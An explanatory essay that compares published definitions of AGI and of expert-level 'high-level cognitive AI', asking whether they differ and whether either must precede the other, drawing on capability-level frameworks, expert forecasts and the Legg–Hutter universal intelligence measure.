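# Whether high-level cognitive AI and artificial general intelligence are distinct, and whether one must come before the other

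## The terms and the possible relations between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. Researchers call a system narrow when it is competent at one task or a small family of related tasks. The chess program Stockfish is narrow AI because it beats every human player but can do nothing outside chess. Specialised scientific AI works in one scientific field or on one kind of scientific task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the far end of this range, is a system that matches capable humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The same AGI could check a tax return, teach fractions to a nine-year-old, plan a house move and learn a newly invented card game.

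High-level cognitive AI (HLCAI), a less familiar category, means a system that does demanding intellectual work at expert human level. One example would be a program that could, as well as a working biologist, read the published work on a disease, propose a mechanism, design an experiment to distinguish that mechanism from the alternatives, and revise the proposal based on the results. People disagree about whether such a program would already be an AGI, would be part of one, or would have to exist before anyone could build one.

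The word "general" in AGI has always referred to breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field on Temple University's website, explains that many AGI researchers regard their subject as the original AI and added the "G" to distinguish it from work on particular problems. The term "high-level" does not have a settled history like this.

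### What "high-level" means

Authors have used "high-level" to mean quite different things. For a poll of AI experts reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted a term that was not tied to any existing camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022 kept the label but set a much higher standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as the forecasting project AI Impacts (2014) records on a page it has since updated. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (2026) instead applies the adjective to abilities involving metaphor, sarcasm, humour, empathy and persuasion, such as understanding a joke.

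The closest published label to HLCAI is probably "Cognitive AI", from *Cognition is All You Need* (2024), a position paper by Spivack, Douglas and colleagues at the company Mindcorp. The term refers to systems for complex knowledge work, which is close to what HLCAI means, but the paper defines the category by its architecture. A Cognitive AI must have a layer of software agents that plans, reasons and keeps its own records, and this layer must sit above a large language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next). The paper lists eighteen functional requirements. A language model alone fails them however good its answers are, because on this view it only mimics cognition.

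HLCAI here means a system that does demanding intellectual work (reasoning, planning, forming and testing hypotheses) at expert human level, whatever its breadth. Because this definition concerns what a system does and leaves open how, a claim about HLCAI can be checked by looking at finished work, which a definition by architecture would not allow. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a usable threshold for "expert", the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill in question. A chemistry system is therefore compared with people who know chemistry, and matching the average chemist is not enough.

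On a rival reading, "high-level" means human-level cognition in every area. Müller and Bostrom's term leans toward this meaning. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) similarly uses "Human-Capable AGI" for a system that is at least human level in each major aspect of intelligence. Read this way, high-level cognitive AI is nearly the same thing as AGI, so most questions about which comes first no longer arise.

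The two terms still do not match exactly, because many professions require manual work and most definitions of AGI exclude physical tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) raises a deeper objection, that humans are not general intelligences. It imagines a company whose new AI fails at various tasks, and whose engineers explain that the system is human-level and most people cannot do those tasks either. That would be a fair defence of a human-level system, but not of a general one.

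### Five claims

Given the working definition, a sentence like "you need AGI for real science" or "expert AI is the road to AGI" could make at least five different claims. A single counterexample would refute any one of them.

1. HLCAI and AGI are the same thing. One system that belongs to one category and not the other refutes this, such as a program that does expert mathematics and is useless at everything else.
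2. HLCAI is a component of AGI, meaning that every AGI has the ability to do expert intellectual work. The counterexample is an AGI without that ability: a machine as versatile as an educated adult, and no better than that adult at research.
3. HLCAI is a prerequisite for AGI, so that nobody can build an AGI unless a separate HLCAI system exists first. An AGI whose builders had no such system would refute it.
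4. AGI is a prerequisite for HLCAI. What refutes this is a system doing expert intellectual work in a world that has no AGI.
5. One of the two merely happens to come first. Here the counterexample is a date. If the claim is that HLCAI arrives before AGI, an AGI that arrives before any HLCAI refutes it, and the other way round.

The fourth claim's condition about a world without AGI matters. Suppose an AGI already exists and designs a specialised physics program that does expert work. The program is not general, but it might not exist without the AGI, so it does not refute the claim. In a world without AGI, the same program would refute both the claim that HLCAI and AGI are the same and the claim that HLCAI needs AGI. It would not refute the claim that HLCAI is a component of AGI. People sometimes conclude from "this system does science and is not general" that "science has nothing to do with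 general intelligence", which does not follow.

Some writers argue that high-level cognitive AI must come before AGI, and others argue the reverse. Spivack and colleagues call Cognitive AI a "necessary precursor" of AGI and add that probabilistic models alone will never reach it. Their Cognitive AI is a layer that depends on a general-purpose language model, so even in their account something broad comes first. An AGI built without that layer would refute their claim. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, describes the opposite view, that a system without the dangerous features of AGI could not advance human knowledge either, because the abilities that make a machine brilliant at engineering also make it brilliant at plotting. An older and milder relative of this idea is the informal term "AI-complete", which computer scientists use for problems they believe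 only an AGI could solve.

The two prerequisite claims cannot both hold for separate systems. If each had to wait for the other, neither would ever appear.

Claims about order alone are much weaker, and forecasts are usually claims of this kind. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll in which 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI estimated when machines would pass three milestones. The respondents' even-odds dates were 2030 for a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for the Turing test (passing as human in conversation) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The group therefore expected convincing general conversation before top-level science, but the dates don't imply that the science depends on the conversation. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues decline to predict an order for several important kinds of AI. One is a system that does all AI research without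 human help, which they think could arrive before or after AGI.

The order in which HLCAI and AGI arrive could refute the claim that one is a prerequisite for the other, but it couldn't establish it. Airships carried paying passengers before aeroplanes did, yet aeroplanes did not need them. If HLCAI arrives some years before AGI, the reason could be that AGI required it, that HLCAI was easier to build, or just coincidence. To show that HLCAI was a prerequisite, someone would have to show that the builders of the AGI relied on it and that no other route was open to them. The first is far easier to show, but it supports only the weaker claim that HLCAI speeds up the arrival of AGI without being required for it. I suspect that people who talk about "stepping stones" often mean this weaker claim.

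### Abilities and systems

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish an ability from a system that has it. If AGI includes expert reasoning by definition, then a system must have expert reasoning to count as AGI, but this doesn't determine what engineers have to build first. A decathlete must be able to throw a javelin but doesn't need to have been a javelin specialist first. Similarly, a single system could acquire expert reasoning along with its other abilities, or after them, without a separate HLCAI at any stage of its development.

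The literature uses the same vocabulary for claims about abilities and claims about systems. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks, or to know when to ask a human for help, a key prerequisite for generality, meaning that a general system must have it. Spivack and colleagues write of a necessary precursor, meaning a kind of system that has to come earlier. Reading a definition carefully can settle a claim about abilities, but a claim about systems needs evidence about how systems get built.

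Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Reasoning is one, planning falls under another (executive functions), and problem solving is a composite that draws on several. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do. But their scheme describes only what a system can do, not how it works inside, so it gives no reason to expect a stand-alone reasoning machine on the way to general intelligence.

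One difficulty with the distinction is deciding where a system ends. A modern AI product is usually a model plus instructions, search tools, other programs and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole combination, but they acknowledge that the same model may then be credited with more intelligence because of the software around it.

A general-purpose model might call AlphaFold whenever it needs the shape of a protein. The two can be counted as one system that has predicting protein structures among its abilities, or as separate systems, in which case the general-purpose model depends on a specialised system that existed earlier. Even if they are counted separately, AlphaFold was a prerequisite only if there was no other way to get the ability.

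### Four examples on two questions

Breadth and intellectual level are separate, and a system can have much more of one than the other. A hypothetical rat-like robot, for example, could find its way around unfamiliar buildings, learn where the charging points are, and avoid whatever has hurt it before.

| System | Is it broad? | Does it do high-level intellectual work? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | No, one game | Arguable: it plans better than any human, inside that game |
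| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | No, one kind of prediction | Arguable: it beats top scientists at one task within science |
| Rat-like robot | Fairly, by the standards of animals | No |
| General-purpose language model | Yes for tasks in text, with gaps elsewhere | In some fields, depending on the model |

Chess computers show that an AI can get much better at a task without becoming more general. The LessWrong entry *relative ability* describes their progress. In 1986 they were weaker than human masters but capable of a surprising move. By 2006 they always won, and by about 2016 human advice no longer improved their play. They remained chess computers throughout. It is not obvious whether playing chess is "demanding intellectual work", but the definition of HLCAI lists planning, and people used to see chess as a prime example of intellectual ability. If chess counts, then the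 chess program Stockfish is an HLCAI, and the claim that HLCAI needs AGI is false. Defenders of that claim presumably have in mind work where nobody supplies the rules or the question, and it seems fair to judge the claim on that kind of work.

AlphaFold is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman but narrow because it performs a single task better than the world's top scientists. Like a good hypothesis, a predicted structure gives a biologist something to test. AlphaFold does this one step of the work superbly, but the biologist chooses the protein, has a reason to care about its shape, and decides what to do if the prediction is wrong.

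A rat-like robot is the reverse case. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* treats generality as a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the flexible learning of a dog, to human learning, so an animal can be general to a degree without being at all intellectual. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a similar progression from instinct, to learning from one's own experience, to learning from the experience of others. The robot would be somewhere around the middle.

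The robot would not be an AGI, because AGI is defined by comparison with people. The top level of the graded scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) requires the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, and the robot would do very few of them. It still matters for the question of order, because a laboratory that started with animal-like breadth and added expertise at the end would be on a route to AGI that does not include building HLCAI first.

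Of the four, only the language model has a serious claim to a yes in both columns. Morris and colleagues judged the models of September 2023 to be competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple code, and not much better than an unskilled person at most others. Those ratings are now out of date. The harder problem is that both properties are matters of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the earlier scheme for treating generality as either present or absent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that are expert at some skills and passable at the rest.

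A language model that does expert work in several fields but performs poorly in others could be an HLCAI with an unusually wide range, or an AGI with gaps in its abilities. Which description fits depends on the threshold for AGI, which is still unsettled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that even the scheme of Morris and colleagues needs further specification before anyone can convert percentiles into levels.

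## What the published definitions imply

The oldest pair of terms, strong and weak AI, has little to do with breadth or level. The philosopher John Searle described strong AI in 1980 as the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and understands things. Weak AI treats the computer only as a tool for studying minds. A theorem prover could be better than any living mathematician and still be weak AI if it understood nothing, while a machine with the inner life of a mouse would be strong AI. In their review of nine attempts to define AGI or something close to it, Morris and colleagues set strong AI aside because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

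The term "AGI" shifted the contrast to breadth, but Gubrud's 1997 definition also required a high level of ability. It described systems that reason with general knowledge and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Those operations include designing weapons and running laboratories, so an AGI in Gubrud's sense would do expert intellectual work as well as many other kinds of work.

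Later definitions are less clear about this. Legg and Goertzel popularised the definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. An AGI must be able to do research if the people are the best in each field, but not if they are ordinary adults. Much of the disagreement about how HLCAI relates to AGI comes from different choices of tasks and people.

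### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task, compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems date from September 2023, and the team calls their placement approximate.

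| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Toxicity detectors such as Jigsaw; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; the image question-answerer PaLI; IBM's Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | None |
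| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

HLCAI corresponds to the Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman rows of this grid, in either column, and AGI corresponds to the general column. A system can therefore be either one without the other, or both. A system in one of those three rows is not necessarily an HLCAI, since Grammarly is in the Expert row and correcting spelling is not very demanding intellectually.

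The obvious candidate for an AGI that is not an HLCAI is a Competent AGI, which has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The word "skilled" makes this a higher bar than it seems, because the median adult knows almost no chemistry, while the median adult skilled in chemistry is a working chemist. If the list of tasks includes chemistry, contract law and topology, a Competent AGI would be a middling professional in all three, which no human is. It would fall short of the 90th percentile in each but might still be very useful in a laboratory. If the list contains only tasks that most adults do, a Competent AGI might know no topology.

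Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, specify what share of them a system must master, or say whether any are compulsory, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Under their grid, a system could therefore be bad at research and still qualify as an Expert AGI, as long as research is a small enough part of the list.

The team also places other people's definitions on its scale. The claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs matches Emerging AGI. Legg's definition is closest to Competent AGI, as is Murray Shanahan's, which requires a machine that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, which is closer to Exceptional AGI. AGI in OpenAI's sense almost self-evidently includes expert intellectual work, but there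 is no reason to think that AGI in the Emerging sense does. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI. Some are expert work, such as writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form, while others, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, are not.

In their section on autonomy, Morris and colleagues describe "AI as an Expert", in which the AI leads the work and a human gives guidance or does subtasks. Their example is scientific discovery, such as protein folding. They judge this arrangement possible with Exceptional Narrow AI and likely with Expert AGI. So in their view AI-led science does not require AGI, but a narrow system would have to perform better than a general one to take the lead. They explain that general systems have uneven abilities, so one with a modest overall rating may be much stronger at particular tasks.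 These are judgements rather than measurements, and people still choose the question in protein folding.

The numbered levels do not specify the order in which systems must be built. A laboratory could start with a narrow expert system and broaden it, or start with a weak general one and improve it. The language models of 2023 followed the second path. Morris and colleagues do think the order in which a system acquires its skills matters for safety, and they give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it is strong in ethical reasoning.

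*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses a finer scale of generality with five degrees, on which an HLCAI could also become more general one degree at a time.

### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different mental tests and grouping the tests into broad abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of these abilities for machines and give each a weight of 10%, so that 100% means AGI.

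| Ability (maximum 10%) | Example of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain how the Cold War ended | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduce who fits a set of clues | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2% | 4% |
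| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotate a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal, copy text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first four abilities are the closest to intellectual work. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points available for them and 21 of the 60 for the rest. A system with full marks in those four and zero in the rest would have an AGI score of 40%, even though a mathematician might find it an excellent colleague.

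The sharpest contrast in the table is between reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven points, and memory storage, where it scored zero. Its reasoning points were two for deduction, two out of four for induction, two for working out what other people know, and one for planning. It got none for adaptation, which requires a system to discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

This combination is less strange in a language model than in a person because of how the models work. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and those weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A reasoning puzzle includes all the clues in the prompt, such as who knows whom, who has a master's degree and who comes from Shanghai. They stay available while the model works because they are in its context window, the text it can take in at once. In a storage test, time passes between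 the lesson and the question. For example, a user might show the model the draft of a novel on Monday and ask in a new conversation on Tuesday how it ended. Reading the draft changed none of the weights, so the model has nothing to recall. People with severe amnesia may similarly solve a puzzle but be unable to remember having seen it.

Developers can work around the gap by putting old conversations back into the context window or by giving the model a searchable file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the weakness matters for HLCAI too, because a scientific project often takes months and depends on remembering earlier failures. But HLCAI is defined by finished work, so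 a system that relies on notes to produce that work, as human scientists do, still qualifies.

The definition also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that settled a famous conjecture would score no higher in it. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, because they are measuring abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and they exclude both the pooled expertise of all such people and specialised economic know-how. A machine could therefore score 100%, and count as an AGI, without being an expert researcher in any field or being better at original science than a very accomplished school-leaver. HLCAI, which performs at the 90th percentile of people in a field, is therefore not a component of AGI so defined.

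Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total score can hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90% and still be amnesic, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The models' scores also date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The scores are therefore better evidence that a model can be much better at expert reasoning than at ordinary memory than of how large that gap is now.

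### Human-level but not general, and general but not human-level

Both frameworks take people as the standard of generality. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects that standard in *Human ≠ AGI*. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. An AGI would then have the abilities of every possible narrow system, and people would not count as general. Yampolskiy thinks people are unlikely to be able to learn some things that narrow programs can already do, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording or predicting from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes.

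Yampolskiy borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun to show that some tasks are beyond human learning. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain, arranged to suit the wiring of the visual cortex. If a surgeon inserted a device that scrambled the fibres in a fixed pattern, no information would be lost, but LeCun argues that the person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. A computer whose design doesn't depend on neighbouring points staying next to each other would not have this problem. For more ordinary tasks, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people learn the task and checking whether 120 years would be long enough.

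Under this definition, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and human-level AI is at most a part of it. Expert science is then a component of AGI, but a system that does expert science meets only a tiny fraction of the requirement, so one would expect HLCAI long before AGI. The definition is so demanding that it is not much use for describing any system people are likely to build soon.

Yampolskiy also allows for limited generality, in which an agent is general within some set of domains. Animals have it across a smaller set of domains than people do, and the rat-like robot would have it too. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, but still speaks of rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't require full generality, since people lack it, and a system such as the robot can have some generality while remaining below human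 level. Goertzel's "human-capable AGI" requires both breadth and human level, which rules out the robot and also a brilliant program that only proves theorems.

Researchers can classify the same fact differently. Yampolskiy notes that very few people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics and concludes that people differ in how general they are. In the grid of Morris and colleagues, a physicist's advantage would be higher performance on one kind of task. Building an HLCAI means moving towards AGI if research ability is a form of breadth, as Yampolskiy thinks, but not necessarily if it is only high performance in one field.

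### Whether generality is the right goal

LeCun has since gone from doubting generality to proposing that the field drop AGI as its aim. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he and his co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argue that people only seem general because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Their example is chess, which they say humans play badly. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good by human standards, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily.

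Goldfeder and colleagues argue partly from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that, roughly, no learning method is best for every problem. A method that does well on some problems therefore does so because it suits them. They add that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training on one task harms performance on another because the two compete for the same capacity. Their example of success is AlphaFold, and they think it highly unlikely that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist.

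If they are right, HLCAI does not require AGI, and the best scientific systems will be specialized. Whether anyone ever builds a single general system would matter little to science.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk disputed on X the claim that human intelligence isn't general. They said the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but that doesn't mean it does well in every conceivable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and that under those limits they handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

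Both sides can be right about this, because the size of the sliver depends on which problems one counts. Most conceivable problems have no regularity that any learner could use, and nobody wants them solved. Morris and colleagues require only a wide range of human cognitive tasks, so an argument about infinitely many tasks does not apply to their definition. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless list it as not feasible with finite resources, which seems too strong. Their table of failed definitions is also careless in places. They list OpenAI's definition twice, once wrongly crediting it to Morris and colleagues, and fault it for inconsistency in one row and for being impossible to assess in the other.

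Their better argument is that, with the same resources, a system that does one thing has an advantage over a system that must do many, unless the tasks help each other. How often they do would have to be tested by experiment. Yampolskiy suggests that the theorem would not limit an AI that contains many algorithms and picks the right one for each problem. Goldfeder and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a broad system could match a specialist by sending each query to a specialised part of itself. The disagreement is then partly about whether to call the result one general system or a collection of narrow ones.

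They instead propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This follows François Chollet, who defines intelligence by the efficiency of learning, although they object to his calling the range of human abilities general.

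SAI is a very broad requirement for a paper that argues against generality. A system that can learn to beat people at anything they do would also meet Shanahan's definition of AGI, which requires only that it can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. The main change is the shift from what a system can already do to what it can learn to do, which affects which kind of AI must come first. If engineers build each specialist separately, as DeepMind built AlphaFold, expert systems can come first without any general system. But if the specialists are produced by one fast learner that adapts to each field in turn, that broad system has to exist before they do.

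### Where the bar stands in 2026

Musser writes in *Scientific American* that the meaning of AGI has slipped since only technical papers used the term (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Some definitions now in use are much stricter than others. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one of the strict ones, which requires an AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Under that definition, every AGI can do expert intellectual work, including science at least as good as the best human scientists produce.

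Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, now uses it for two thresholds. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises them from his interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In the interview, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. By 25 November 2026, he put it above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026).

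By these thresholds, HLCAI is part of full AGI but not of minimal AGI, because most people don't do expert research. Legg's forecast doesn't quite imply that ordinary competence will come before scientific brilliance, because a system could produce new theories while still failing at something most people find easy. Such a system would be neither a minimal nor a full AGI.

One persistent weakness on an ordinary task is enough to fail Legg's test, however good the system is at mathematics. A system must first pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then search for weak points for months, and it passes if they find none. This is a more formal version of an idea Legg described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that for practical purposes an AGI exists once people who try can no longer find a cognitive task on which the machine does worse than humans.

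Hassabis's standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis has shortened an earlier forecast to two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029.

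The Einstein Test treats high-level intellectual work as a mark of AGI, since it tests for the best that human minds have done. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail it. It is a weak test of breadth, because a system built for theoretical physics might pass and still be unable to plan a birthday party. Such a system would be an HLCAI but not an AGI. The test would also be hard to run cleanly, since any trace of later physics in the training data would invalidate it.

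Google DeepMind gives no single answer. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI with Legg and Hassabis among its directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay defines an AGI as a machine with every mental ability found in a human brain. This could mean the abilities that nearly every brain has, such as memory and perception, or everything that any brain has ever managed. The first reading is close to Legg's minimal AGI and the second to Hassabis's definition, and only the second includes expert science. The essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

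Others think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were AGIs because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a model can attempt mathematics but does not reliably get it right. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to the confusion over definitions and object that language alone does not make a system intelligent.

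After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, company leaders also claimed that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying so, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither named a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's published results with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed, none of which is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

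ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score does not prove AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for this kind of adaptation, and the difference between Astra's two scores suggests that what a system can retain still matters a great deal.

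The choice among these definitions can reverse the order of arrival. If breadth alone is enough, AGI existed in 2023, in models that were poor at mathematics, and it came before HLCAI. By Legg's standard, HLCAI came first. In September 2026, the month in which Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that an unreleased model found the proof and that the proof is computer-checked. Because the proof has passed that check, it shows that expert reasoning does not require AGI in Legg's sense. Someone who agrees with Brockman that AGI already existed can still hold that such reasoning requires AGI.

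The AGI Society cautions that the discovery of the proof is not evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, because a more capable model found it and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Several systems together may be able to do things that none of them could do alone.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. On this view, a research group made up of a theorem prover, a protein specialist and a model that talks to people could qualify as an AGI even though none of its members did. Some of those members might be HLCAIs that existed before the group, in which case HLCAI would have come before that AGI.

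## What formal theory says a general system must contain

The definitions above all depend on a list of tasks or a choice of people to compare machines with. Some researchers have tried to define general intelligence mathematically, without such a list. Others have proved theorems about what a sufficiently general system must be like. A proof that generality requires expert reasoning would settle much of the question about HLCAI and AGI. The known results are much weaker, but one identifies something that a general agent must contain.

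### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
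- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
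- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

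To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first two are simple games. The third is a laboratory in which the agent earns reward by working out how unknown compounds react.

| Agent | Game 1 (weight 1/2) | Game 2 (weight 1/4) | Laboratory (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
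| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The generalist is mediocre at everything, but it scores three and a half times as much as the perfect chemist. Even if it could do nothing in the laboratory, it would score 0.375 and still rank higher. Because the measure rewards breadth, it can rank a system that does no science above one that does science perfectly. A real laboratory would also take far more than three bits to describe, which would make the chemist's score tiny.

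Legg and Hutter reach a similar result for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. The learner cannot plan even two steps ahead, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because almost every environment has some simple regularity it can exploit, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

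In the toy case, however, an agent can get at most 0.75 from the two games, so any higher score requires some success in the laboratory. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on the full measure. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected future reward. Researchers have proved that AIXI comes to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent can. Such an agent would do science wherever science was rewarded and early mistakes were not fatal. Whether expert research is a component of general intelligence therefore depends on how high a score counts as general.

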